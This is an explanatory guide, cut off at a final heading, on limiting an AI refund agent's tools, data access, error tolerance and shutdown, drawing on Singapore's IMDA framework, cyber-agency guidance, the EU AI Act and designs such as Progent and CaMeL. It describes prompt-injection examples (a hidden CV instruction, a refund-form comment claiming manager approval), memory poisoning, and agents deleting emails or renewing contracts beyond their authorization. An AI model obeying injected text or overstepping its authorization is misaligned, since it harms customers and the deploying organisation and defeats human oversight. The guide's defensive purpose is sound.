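# Limiting an AI agent before deployment: its tools, its data, its acceptable error rate and how to stop it

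## What an AI agent can reach, how it goes wrong and where limits apply

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to plan and take actions over several steps towards a goal. It can produce text, as a chatbot does, but it can also look up a record, send an email or make a payment, using functions that engineers call tools. Before deploying an agent, an organisation has to decide which tools and data the agent can reach, what error rate is acceptable, and how someone will stop the agent if it goes wrong.

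Refunds are a realistic example. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, sells customer service software. Its *Amazon Connect launches Model Context Protocol (MCP) support* (2025) describes agents that look up an order, process a refund and update the customer's record with no human involved. MCP is a standard way of connecting models to tools. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) reports that AWS extended the product line a year later.

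An invented retailer uses an agent of this kind to make 10,000 refund decisions a month. The refunds average $40, so the agent decides on about $400,000 a month. The retailer caps each refund at $100. Having an employee review a decision costs $2, so reviewing all of them would cost $20,000 a month. The agent has four tools, which let it read orders, issue refunds, write emails and delete customer accounts.

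### How the loop works

A language model only produces text, so other software has to turn that text into action. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, calls this software the harness and describes an agent's work as a loop of planning, acting and observing.

Suppose a customer writes that a $35 kettle arrived cracked. The harness first assembles the context, which is all the text the model will read on this pass: the retailer's standing instructions, the customer's message and anything in the agent's memory. The model requests an order lookup. The harness runs the lookup and adds the result to the context. On the next pass, the model reads the longer context and requests a $35 refund. The harness makes the payment and adds the confirmation. The third pass produces an email to the customer. On the fourth,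 the model writes a closing message and requests no tool, which ends the loop.

*Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) includes the complete loop of a research prototype, which takes only 18 lines of code. One of those lines sets a maximum number of passes. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes how loops without an effective limit can go on triggering model calls and tool calls indefinitely. If the refund agent repeated a tool call, it could repeat a payment.

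No refund is paid until the harness runs the refund tool, so ordinary code can first inspect each request and refuse it, whatever the model has written. The retailer can also choose beforehand which tools to connect, or set limits on the whole run, such as a maximum number of passes or a cap on total payments.

### Action space and autonomy

Two agents with the same model can carry very different risks. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), official guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes an agent's action space from its autonomy. The action space is everything the agent can do with its tools and permissions. Autonomy is how far the agent decides its own steps without human approval, and it depends on how detailed the agent's instructions are and how closely people are involved.

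An agent can have a small action space and a lot of autonomy, or the reverse. In one of IMDA's examples, a software engineering agent can search and read any file on its own initiative but cannot change anything, so it has a small action space and a good deal of autonomy. Another can browse the web and modify files, but only with human approval at each step. The refund agent would resemble the second if an employee had to approve every tool call. The World Economic Forum (2025) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, which has a fair amount of autonomy but very little authority (the Forum's word for what an agent has permission to do). It treats both as design choices that the deployer makes and can change.

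Distinguishing an agent's action space from its autonomy is useful because they affect different parts of the risk, which IMDA treats as a function of likelihood and impact. IMDA lists the scope of the agent's actions, their reversibility and access to sensitive data among the factors that affect impact. Autonomy and the complexity of the task raise likelihood. So the action space mostly determines how much harm an error can do, and autonomy how often errors happen. But access to external systems appears on both lists, since an agent connected to the outside world can do damage there and also takes in text that strangers wrote.

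The first thing to ask about a tool in the action space is whether it reads or writes data, because a tool that only reads a database cannot alter it. The second is whether the organisation can undo what the tool does. The refund agent's tools compare as follows.

| Tool | Reads or writes | Can the retailer undo a wrong call? | What a wrong call can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read orders | Reads | No, if private data reached the wrong person | A customer's name, address and purchases exposed |
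| Issue a refund | Writes | Sometimes, by recovering the money | Up to $100 |
| Write an email | Writes | No | A false promise, or leaked data |
| Delete an account | Writes | Only from a backup | The customer's history, perhaps the customer |

IMDA gives permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments as examples of irreversible actions. Those are the agent's three write tools.

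An agent can overstep just by reading data. Zhao and Lin (2026), in *DEPUTYBENCH*, a test of agents in business settings, point out that a company's agent usually has far wider access than the person making the request. In their example, an agent is asked to pay an invoice to a new recipient. It opens the recipient's confidential bank record while it is still checking whether the company has verified that recipient. The check fails and the agent rightly refuses to pay, but it has already read a record it should not have opened. The refund agent can likewise open every customer's orders, although each customer is entitled to see only their own.

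The standard answer is least privilege, which means giving the agent only the tools, data and permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent told to comment on one numbered issue in a software project. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in the comment box, and have access to nothing else in the project. But a general-purpose agent's task isn't known until the user types it, so nobody can write the permissions in advance. The retailer can, because refund work is much the same from one day to the next. Refunds never require deleting an account, so the retailer can remove the account-deletion tool before the agent handles its first request.

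### Four ways to go wrong

The simplest failure is a mistake, such as misreading an order and refunding $60 for a $40 shirt, or turning down a valid claim. Turning down a valid claim costs the retailer nothing that day but may lose it the customer. An agent can also choose the wrong tool, or the right tool with the wrong input. Reid and colleagues list several habits of language models that lead to such mistakes: they fabricate answers, lose track of long tasks, misstate their own confidence and respond differently to small changes of wording. They also distinguish capability from reliability. An agent that can resolve a hard refund case once may fail on the same case the next time, and with 10,000 decisions a month, the retailer needs consistent decisions more than it needs an agent that can sometimes resolve hard cases.

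An agent can also take actions beyond its authority. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, describe a user who asks an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete. The agent returns its suggestions, but it has already archived several threads and deleted some messages. The deleted emails were only promotions, so nothing of value was lost. Zhang and colleagues still count this as a failure, an out-of-authorization action, because the agent was technically able to delete emails but the user had not authorized it to. The refund agent would do the same if a customer complained about marketing emails and it deleted the customer's account to stop them. This differs from a mistake in the assigned task because the agent may do that task well and also do something unauthorized, which a measure of task success will not detect.

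In the third case, somebody wants the agent to go wrong. Prompt injection is text in a web page, email or file that the agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve it for interview. A fraudster could attack the refund agent through the comment box on the returns form, by writing that a manager has already approved $100 and the agent must pay at once. That comment enters the same context as the retailer's instructions. According to David C, a model doesn't inherently distinguish instructions from data, because it only predicts the next piece of text, so developers may never fully remove the weakness. SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a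 web form runs as a database command, has a complete fix because databases can enforce that distinction.

What the attacker gains depends on the action space. David C advises designers to assume the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. For the refund agent, the worst case is $100 refunds for as long as the attack lasts, other customers' orders sent out by email, and deleted accounts. Training the model to resist helps, but Christodorescu and colleagues note that a prohibition trained into a model holds only with some probability, and that an attacker can exploit the 1% of cases that a 99% accurate check gets wrong. An error rate measured on ordinary customers is a poor guide to this risk, because the attacker chooses the wording and can keep trying.

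Finally, one error can cause others in later steps. Suppose the agent records the wrong order number. It then refunds the wrong customer, emails that customer the details of someone else's purchase and marks the wrong parcel as returned, though each of these steps is correct given what came before it. IMDA describes the same pattern in a supply chain, where one invented stock figure leads later steps to order far too much or too little. Small error rates also add up over long tasks. If a case takes five steps, each step is right 98% of the time, errors are independent and nothing catches them, the agent gets the whole case right about 90% of the time (0.98⁵).

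These failures need different limits. An acceptable error rate suits plain mistakes, because the retailer can measure how often they occur. The firmer protection against unauthorized actions and injected instructions is to make the agent unable to carry them out. Errors that carry over from one step to the next need checks between steps and a way to halt a run that has gone wrong.

### Why the decisions come first, and come together

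Tightening an agent's limits only as problems appear after deployment works badly when its actions are irreversible, and worse when they are fast. Reid and colleagues warn that failures among agents can spread faster than a human can intervene. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook for companies, recommends formalising limits before deployment. It reports that organisations understand what an agent can do but struggle to define what it should be allowed to do.

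It makes sense to start with the agent's action space, because it determines how much an error costs. Suppose the retailer will tolerate $2,000 a month in wrong refunds. If the average wrong refund costs $40, that allows 50 errors in 10,000 decisions, or 0.5%. At $20 each, it allows 100 errors, or 1%. Reid and colleagues make the general point that a higher failure rate may be acceptable where the potential harm is minor. Now suppose a wrongly deleted account costs $400 in lost business. The same $2,000 would cover only five of those errors. The retailer doesn't need to set an error rate for deletions if the agent has no delete tool.

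Smaller limits also cost money. If the retailer lowered the cap to $50 and a quarter of requests exceeded it, employees would have to review 2,500 cases a month at a cost of $5,000, which could easily be more than the lower cap saves.

The calculation should also include how quickly someone can halt the agent, because the cap limits each refund but not the total. At its usual pace, the agent makes about 333 decisions a day. If a fault made it pay out $100 every time, the retailer would lose about $33,000 in a day, or about $1,400 if someone stopped it within an hour. An agent caught in a loop could go much faster, and the cap on each refund would then do little to limit the loss unless the number of refunds was also limited.

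Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company that IMDA uses as a case study, applied this reasoning to its internal IT requests. It scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether the company could reverse it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. The agent now handles about 60% of requests by itself, such as password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes. The case study gives no error rates, so it doesn't show whether this division is the right one.

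### What kinds of evidence there are

Official guidance shows what regulators and companies currently consider sensible. IMDA revised its framework after feedback from more than 60 companies, so it is a good record of practice but weak evidence that the practice works. Theoretical conclusions are only as reliable as their assumptions. For example, the five-step calculation above doesn't hold if a later step catches an earlier error. Regulated industries have records of the error rates they accept, but these are for people and machines that fail differently from language models.

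Controlled experiments come closest to measuring agents' behavior directly. Zhang and colleagues ran 286 tasks across 24 combinations of model, settings and harness, and agents took unauthorized actions in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The tasks were based on documented cases of agents overstepping, and the researchers deliberately left the forbidden action available. The figure therefore shows how often agents overstep under pressure when nothing blocks them, and a deployed agent with proper permissions should overstep less often.

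Usage data shows how much freedom people give their agents in real work, but only for tasks they already trust an agent with. Incidents and demonstrated attacks, such as the 11 that Christodorescu and colleagues collect, prove that a failure is possible and often show which safeguard was missing. They cannot show how often it happens, because nobody counts the runs in which nothing went wrong.

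## What governments and standards bodies ask for before deployment

Most official texts on AI agents are advice. The European Union's AI Act is law, but its requirements on testing, accuracy and stopping a system cover only the uses it classes as high-risk, and they do not apply until December 2027. The advisory texts go into detail on tools, data and human control. Neither they nor the Act gives a figure for how often an agent may be wrong.

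### Singapore: safeguards in proportion to risk

IMDA published version 1.5 of its framework in May 2026 and updated it in June. The framework is voluntary, and most of its recommendations are things organisations "should consider". The first is whether to use an agent at all, since software that follows fixed steps may do the job better. If an agent still looks suitable, the organisation assesses how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do.

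The first impact factor is how much error is tolerable in the domain. IMDA contrasts an agent that executes financial transactions, which need high accuracy, with one that summarises internal meetings. The table applies the full list of factors to the refund agent, assuming the retailer has already removed the account-deletion tool.

| Factor | Affects | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance of error in the domain | Impact | Low for payments in general, but each refund is at most $100 |
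| Access to sensitive data | Impact | Names, addresses and purchases |
| Access to external systems | Impact and likelihood | Sends email to customers and reads what they write |
| Scope of actions | Impact | One tool that reads, two that write |
| Reversibility | Impact | Some refunds recoverable, emails not |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | Depends on how closely a set procedure binds it |
| Complexity of the task | Likelihood | Few steps, though some claims need judgment |
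| Agent supplied or run by an outside party | Likelihood | Higher if a vendor won't show how its agent works |
| Complexity of the system | Likelihood | Low, with a single agent |

IMDA gives no weights for these factors and no formula for combining them. The domain alone is also a poor guide to the cost of an error. The refund agent handles money, but its largest single payment is $100. A wrong summary of a board meeting could cost far more if a director acted on it. The retailer must therefore still estimate the cost of each kind of error itself.

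Besides least privilege for tools and data, IMDA recommends giving the agent a standard procedure to follow where one exists, and having a way to take the agent offline if it malfunctions. It prefers deterministic limits, which ordinary code or access control enforces regardless of what the model outputs. The retailer's $100 cap is deterministic if the payment tool enforces it, but not if it is only written in the agent's instructions. For risks that fixed rules capture badly, such as harmful content, IMDA says a second model may be the better check. Where a limit is less reliable, it advises adding monitoring or human review.

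IMDA's rule of thumb is that people should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. By default, the refund agent can open every customer's orders. Under this rule, it could open only those of the customer it is dealing with.

The advice on human approval is harder to apply. IMDA recommends approval before irreversible actions, including payments. It also describes arrangements in which a human approves only payments above a set amount, and it leaves the choice to the organisation. Following the recommendation literally would require employees to review every refund the agent proposes, at a cost of up to $20,000 a month. If the approval system fails, for instance because no supervisor can be reached, IMDA advises refusing the action by default.

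IMDA also warns that reviewers tire and come to trust a system that is usually right. To catch this, it suggests tracking how long reviewers take and how often they reject or change what the agent proposes. A low rejection rate may mean that reviewers are approving everything without looking, or it may mean that the agent is good. If 1% of proposed refunds are wrong, careful reviewers will reject about 1%, so the retailer needs a separate measure of the agent's errors to interpret the rate.

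IMDA recommends a gradual rollout, starting with trained users, safer tools or lower-risk systems. Once the agent is running, serious alerts may call for halting it until a human has reviewed the problem, and a catastrophic malfunction may call for shutting it down and switching to a fallback. IMDA doesn't specify how fast a halt should be. For the retailer, the cost was about $1,400 for an hour's delay and $33,000 for a day's.

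The last step before deployment is to judge the residual risk, the risk left after all these measures. IMDA's test is whether it is "of a tolerable level and can be accepted". The framework doesn't give a tolerable level for any domain or a method for deriving one. It makes senior leaders responsible for defining permitted uses and limits on data access, which suggests that they should set the tolerable level too. At the retailer, an executive should therefore be the one to accept $2,000 a month in wrong refunds, and the engineers should build to that figure.

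### Six cyber agencies: low-risk tasks only

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is stricter. The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote it with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Its introduction advises organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. The paper also suggests considering whether the task needs doing at all. The retailer might, for example, pay every claim under $10 without assessing it.

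The conclusion of the same document is milder. There the agencies advise deploying agents in stages, "beginning with" low-risk tasks. Much of the guidance in between concerns riskier actions. For high-stakes actions, for instance, the agencies recommend that several agents agree and a human then approve, which would be unnecessary if agents never took such actions. The most natural way to reconcile these passages is to treat the restriction as temporary, since the agencies tie their caution to the period before security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. However, a compliance officer who reads only the introduction will take the restriction as an unconditional rule.

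ASD's ACSC and its partners don't define "low-risk" or "non-sensitive", so it isn't clear whether the refund agent qualifies. A $40 refund is low-risk by most standards, but a customer's address and purchase history are personal data, so a strict reader would call the task sensitive. The retailer could strengthen its case by having the order tool return only the item, price and delivery status, and letting ordinary code fill in the customer's address where an email needs it.

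**Privilege.** One of the agencies' invented scenarios involves an agent similar to the refund agent. An organisation uses it to sort customer support tickets and look up accounts, then adds a scheduling component from another company without properly reviewing what that component can access. An attacker takes over the component. The system checked permissions only once, at start-up, and stored the result, so the agent can still call account-management functions that should need a fresh check each time. The attacker then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds, because nothing separates them from the compromised agent.

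ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend checking authorization on every request, issuing credentials for powerful actions only when the agent needs them, and keeping agents with different functions apart. They also recommend barring agents from changing their own privileges. The system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.

**Staged rollout.** The agencies recommend giving an agent little access and autonomy at first, adding more as evaluation supports it, and removing access after failures. An agent approved for low-risk work should not be able to move into riskier work by itself. The retailer's agent, for example, could first draft decisions for employees, then pay refunds up to $20, and reach the $100 cap only if its record at each stage is good enough. The guidance does not define "good enough", so the retailer would have to define it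 with an acceptable error rate.

**Reversibility.** The agencies want organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. They recommend keeping earlier versions of the system so that operators can return to one they know works well. This restores the agent but doesn't undo what it did. If a faulty update makes the agent overpay, returning to an earlier version stops further overpayments but doesn't recover the money already paid. The agencies therefore also want a human to approve actions that are hard to reverse before the agent takes them.

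**Halting.** ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that humans be able to interrupt an agent mid-task, and that the agent stop and escalate by default when a situation is uncertain. They also recommend automatic protections, such as limits on the rate of activity and rules that cut the agent's permissions when it does something unexpected. Systems should also be designed to keep partly working when some functions fail, according to the same guidance. For example, a refund agent that has lost its payment tool could still look up orders and prepare cases for employees.

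### Whether to rule out a class of uses

IMDA and the agencies agree on much, including least privilege, gradual rollout and human approval of irreversible actions. They disagree about using agents for sensitive or higher-risk tasks. IMDA would allow this with stronger safeguards if the organisation finds the remaining risk tolerable, but the agencies, at least in their introduction, would not.

The argument for the agencies' rule is that no one can measure the risk well. Safeguards in proportion to risk depend on an accurate estimate of it, and ASD's ACSC and its partners consider current evaluations too weak to provide one. Small changes in wording can alter the results, tests only partly capture real conditions, and agents may behave differently during evaluation. If the retailer measures an error rate of 1% but the true rate in use is 5%, every safeguard it sized for 1% will be too small.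 A rule that excludes sensitive tasks doesn't depend on that measurement. It also suits much of the agencies' audience, because a failure in critical infrastructure harms people who had no say in accepting the risk.

However, risk depends on the agent's limits as well as on the task. If one agent can pay refunds only up to $100 and another can pay them with access to the company's bank account, a rule about "sensitive tasks" applies equally to both. Excluding a task also has drawbacks, because someone still has to do it, and employees make mistakes too. An organisation following the agencies' rule still has to estimate risk, because it must judge which tasks are low-risk.

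IMDA itself advises against deploying the current form of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent that launched with limited security controls, in systems that handle sensitive data or financial transactions. The dispute is therefore only about whether an organisation can limit the damage without relying on an estimate of how the agent will behave.

The retailer can limit its financial loss, even if every estimate of the error rate is wrong, by capping refunds at $100 each and $15,000 a day, slightly above the usual daily total of about $13,300. It cannot similarly limit the harm from sending a customer's address to a violent former partner. The agencies' rule is therefore more persuasive for the agent's access to personal data than for its power to pay refunds.

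### The EU AI Act: binding duties that start later

The AI Act divides high-risk systems into two groups. The first covers the areas listed in its Annex III, which include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review, a legal news site. The second covers AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices. Deciding whether to refund a cracked kettle falls into neither group. If the retailer also let the agent decide which customers could have store credit, that use would probably be high-risk.

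Three articles are relevant to the limits an organisation sets before deployment. They mainly impose duties on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market.

Article 9 requires a risk management process that ends with the provider judging the residual risk acceptable. Under the official text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, providers must also test a high-risk system before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined beforehand and that suit its intended purpose. Of the official texts discussed here, this one comes closest to requiring an acceptable error rate. For the store-credit agent, the metric might be the share of creditworthy applicants it turns down, and the threshold 2%. If the provider could set the threshold after testing, it could respond to a result of 3% by choosing a threshold of 4%.

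Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including the ability to stop them. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Neither article specifies how quickly a system must stop or what level of accuracy is appropriate, and neither sets rules specifically for an agent's tool permissions.

A provider therefore has to set a threshold and meet it, but can choose the number. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023), a paper on the 2021 draft of the law, argued that companies should not decide what risk is acceptable without detailed guidance or involvement from regulators, and input from the people affected. This objection still applies because much of the guidance is late.

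The EU AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force six days before that date, amended the Act to postpone them, citing delays to technical standards and to the national authorities that will enforce the rules. It left the text of Articles 9, 14 and 15 unchanged. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the fields in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

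Under the amended rules, the European Union will apply the duties to systems already on the market by then only if their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Agents may not stay exempt for long, because replacing the underlying language model, which a vendor might do every year, could count as a significant change.

The amendment names agents only in a list of technologies that helps define which systems each certification body may assess, and that entry places no limits on agents. Under the Act's transparency rules, which have applied since 2 August 2026, a retailer with customers in the EU must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system.

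### NIST and OWASP: work in progress and a checklist

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still working out what to recommend for agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper that was open for comment until 2 April 2026, describes a possible NIST project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents inside a company. One of these standards is OAuth, which gives software a token for limited access to another system, so that it never needs the user's password.

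The paper's questions are a good guide to what remains unsettled. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need. Christodorescu and colleagues raised the same difficulty about general-purpose agents. Booth and colleagues also ask about data that an agent combines from several sources. An employee might be entitled to see sales by shop and the staff rota, but not a ranking of named colleagues by sales, which an agent could compile from the two. Checking permission for each source separately would not prevent this. They also ask how to prevent a prompt injection and how to limit the damage after one has succeeded.

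A second NIST project concerns overlays, each of which is a selection of security controls from NIST's large catalogue, Special Publication 800-53, adapted to one kind of system. Until 20 October 2026 it was called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, or COSAiS. It is now called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, or COSIS, because an executive order of 29 September told US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The new name does not mean that the project has turned to more powerful systems.

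Two of the five overlays that NIST proposes are for agents, one for single agents and one for several working together. Its project page lists no draft of either. The most advanced overlay document on the page is an annotated outline for predictive AI, from January 2026. Once finished, the overlays would protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. They could help the retailer restrict the agent's access to orders, but not decide how many wrong refunds to accept.

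OWASP, a non-profit that writes security guidance for software developers, publishes a *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*. IMDA and the six agencies both list it as further reading. It is a checklist for threat modelling, which means working out how an attacker could compromise a system before building the defences. The list is advisory and sets no limits of its own.

IMDA gives three common threats to agents and refers readers to another OWASP catalogue for more. In memory poisoning, an attacker plants false information that the agent stores and later relies on, such as a note that a certain customer never needs to return goods. Tool misuse would include getting the refund tool to pay for an order that arrived intact. In privilege compromise, the agent or someone controlling it gains access it should not have. The retailer can check its planned limits against each threat. For example,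 the $100 cap limits the loss from a single wrong refund but does not stop a poisoned memory from producing the same wrong refund every week.

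## How permission limits on tools and data work, and what they can guarantee

A permission policy is a set of rules outside the model that allow each tool call, block it or send it for approval. A good policy keeps the damage within known bounds even if an attacker has full control of the model, but it cannot make the agent's decisions correct. For example, a retailer's agent could refund $35 for a kettle that was never broken, because any reasonable refund limit would allow that amount.

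### Scoping the agent's permissions

The work starts with a list of what the task requires, which should name actions rather than systems. The refund agent has to look up an order, decide on the claim, pay, and tell the customer. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an agent that processes invoices, notices that the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that the invoices keep moving. The vendor and the amount may both be permitted, but renewing the subscription commits the company to a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. Listing the action as "pay approved invoices" would exclude the renewal, while "use the payment system" would allow it.

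The retailer then removes every tool that no action on the list needs, including account deletion, and separates read access from write access. Microsoft describes how teams lose this separation. They give an agent a broad reader role because its first job is only to look things up. Later, when they want it to fix the problems it finds, they grant wider access than they intended instead of redesigning the role. Microsoft recommends using one role for gathering evidence and another for acting on it. The refund agent would have read-only access to the order system and a separate role in the payment system for issuing refunds.

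The remaining tools may still accept inputs that allow misuse. If the refund tool takes an order number, an amount and a card number, an injected instruction could send money to a stranger's card. The retailer could check the card number on every call. It could also remove that input and have the payment system always refund the card that paid, which is safer because it doesn't depend on a check. Other tools need similar restrictions, such as limits on which recipients an email tool accepts, which database tables a query can read and which web domains a browser can open.

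Access to data needs to be limited in the same way. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, propose creating a fresh agent for each task and giving it only the data that the task requires. A component called a data minimizer selects the data, using rules that the system keeps adjusting based on how earlier tasks went. That suits a personal assistant, whose tasks vary widely. Refund cases all need the same few fields, so the retailer can choose them once by hand instead of relying on a model to decide what to release.

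The agent also needs its own identity, an account that no person or other agent uses. Microsoft recommends giving the account a named owner and a written purpose. Otherwise the logs may show that the agent paid a refund but not on whose authority. The account can be permanent, but its credentials should be short-lived. OpenAI describes giving each task a token that records who started it and what it covers, which the agent's software exchanges for a narrower credential that works for one system. OpenAI also advises keeping credentials out of the model's context so that the model cannot leak them. If the refund agent's credentials lasted 15 minutes and covered one customer's case, a thief who copied them could access only that customer's orders, and only until the credentials expired.

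The refund agent reads orders on behalf of a customer but pays refunds on behalf of the retailer. IMDA's rule of thumb, that an agent should have no more access than its user, therefore needs adapting, because customers have no right to issue refunds. IMDA recommends recording the capacity in which an agent acts, and Microsoft warns that teams often leave this unclear. The retailer can make it clear by tying the order tool to the customer's login and the refund tool to the agent's own account.

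The last step is to block everything the policy does not explicitly allow, including actions that nobody thought of or that don't exist yet. OpenAI notes that an update may add a write function to a connector that is currently read-only, and advises blocking the new function until its owner has reviewed it.

The retailer should then try to get around its own permission limits. In one of IMDA's case studies, the consultancy Knovel Engineering did this for City Developments, a Singapore property company whose internal agent answers questions about business data. Knovel logged in as users with restricted access and asked increasingly indirect questions about data they weren't allowed to see, such as a hotel's quarterly revenue. It then compared the answers with those that authorized users received to check for leaks.

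### Instructions, lists and rules on every call

Writing a limit into the agent's instructions is the weakest way to impose it and guarantees nothing, because the model may follow injected text instead. Instructions are still worth writing because they steer the agent away from requests that firmer limits would block, which means fewer failed requests for honest customers.

The simplest firm limit is a list that marks each tool "allow", "ask" or "deny". The harness looks up the tool the model has requested, then runs the call, asks a person or refuses. Denying a tool blocks what it does, provided that every call passes through this check and no permitted tool can do the same thing. The second condition fails easily. An agent that can run operating system commands may be able to delete files even though its file-deletion tool is denied. A list of tool names is also too coarse for payments,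 because the same rule applies to a $35 refund and a $3,500 one.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, check the inputs of each call as well as its name. A Progent rule allows or forbids calls to one tool under stated conditions. It can also specify a fallback for a blocked call, which may be to stop the agent, ask a person, or return an error message so that the agent can try something else. While the refund agent is handling order 48213, the retailer could apply these two rules:

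```
forbid issue_refund when { 100 < amount },
       fallback request user inspection
allow  issue_refund when { order == "48213" },
       fallback return "Refund not permitted"
```

Progent applies "forbid" rules first. A request for $140 matches the first rule and goes to a person for approval. In this case that person must be an employee, because the customer would simply approve it. A request for $35 on order 48213 matches only the second rule, so the payment goes through. A request for $35 on any other order matches neither rule, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule.

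Because ordinary code does the checking, the same call under the same policy always gets the same decision. According to Shi and colleagues, this guarantee does not cover what the agent writes in its answers, or attacks that stay within the permissions the task requires, such as tricking a shopping agent into favoring one seller's product.

The rules also have to be right. In Progent, a language model normally writes them for each task from the user's request, which assumes the user is honest. The retailer can't assume that, because its users are customers, and one of them may be the fraudster. It should write the rules itself and have ordinary code fill in the logged-in customer's order numbers. Progent lets a company write fixed rules, and model-written rules can't override their prohibitions.

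### Sandboxes

Rules on tool calls help little if a permitted tool can run arbitrary code, because the code can do whatever the computer allows. The usual remedy is a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files and a restricted network connection. IMDA recommends sandboxes for high-risk tasks such as running code. OpenAI notes that a harness does not provide this isolation by itself, and that an agent with a command line and unrestricted network access can get around controls placed elsewhere.

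Suppose the retailer had a second agent that analyzed returns by writing small programs and running them in a sandbox. If the sandbox held only a copy of the returns data and had no network connection, a malicious program could ruin the copy but could not reach the original or send anything out.

This holds as long as the sandbox has no flaw and the network rules have no gaps. Every permitted destination is a possible way out for data. If the sandbox can connect to a public file-sharing site, a program can upload the returns data there without breaking any rule.

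Isolation is also less useful for an agent whose job is to affect the outside world. The refund agent needs a connection to the payment system, and a sandbox cannot check whether the agent's requests to that system are appropriate. OpenAI advises placing each limit as close as possible to the effect it is meant to control. The $100 cap therefore belongs in the payment system, where it holds even if the harness has a bug.

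### Tracking where data came from

A check on a refund call can confirm that $35 is below the cap, but not whether the agent requested the refund because of the retailer's refund procedure or because of an instruction in the comment box. The strongest designs therefore restrict how untrusted text can influence privileged calls.

One approach is to set the agent's plan before it reads anything untrusted. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends having a planner write out all the steps and an executor carry them out, with access only to the tool for the current step. Instructions hidden in a web page then cannot add a step, but they can still corrupt the data that passes between steps. In one of its examples, an agent has to find a company report online, summarize it and email the summary to the chief executive. An attacker who controls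 the website can't make the agent do anything else, but can get a phishing message into that email.

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes a system that splits an agent into a trusted agent and an untrusted one. The trusted agent has full access to the tools but does not read untrusted text. When a tool returns such text, the system stores it and gives the trusted agent only a label, such as #DATA1. If the trusted agent needs a fact from the text, such as the date of a conference, it sends a question to the untrusted agent, which can read the text but by default has no tools. The trusted agent receives the answer as another label. It can use labels in its tool calls, and the system substitutes the real text when a call runs.

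The system alerts the user when a label is about to enter the final answer or a privileged call, such as an email. It also does so when the trusted agent wants to follow instructions in the text, such as the installation steps on a web page. The user sees the text and its source, then decides. This guarantees that untrusted text affects a privileged action only if the user has approved it or has chosen to trust its source. The guarantee assumes that the tools work correctly, that someone has classified the data sources correctly and that users read the alerts. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that trusting nothing would produce so many alerts that the system would become hard to use.

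**CaMeL.** Google DeepMind's CaMeL also keeps the planning model away from untrusted text. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension of CaMeL, the planning model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. When the program needs something from an untrusted text, a second model extracts it, and the interpreter stores the result with tags that record where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these tags against a policy. For example, the policy could let the agent show an employee an address taken from a customer's message but not send a parcel to it.

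*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) states what the design guarantees. Untrusted data can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new one. A refund program might work as follows:

1. Look up the order.
2. Have the second model classify the customer's message as "damaged", "missing" or "other".
3. If the answer is "damaged" or "missing" and the price is at most $100, refund the price.
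4. Otherwise, pass the case to an employee.

A comment claiming that a manager has approved $100 cannot change the amount, because the program takes it from the order. But a customer who falsely writes that the kettle arrived cracked still gets $35, because the program has to choose a branch based on the customer's message.

The guarantee about branches comes from CaMeL's design, but protecting the values in the program depends on policies that someone has to write. Like Progent, CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so the retailer would again need to base the program on its own refund procedure and treat the customer's whole message as untrusted. Since that procedure rarely changes, an engineer could write the program once, without a planning model. The result would be close to the fixed-step software that IMDA suggests considering before an agent.

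### Why combinations of permissions matter

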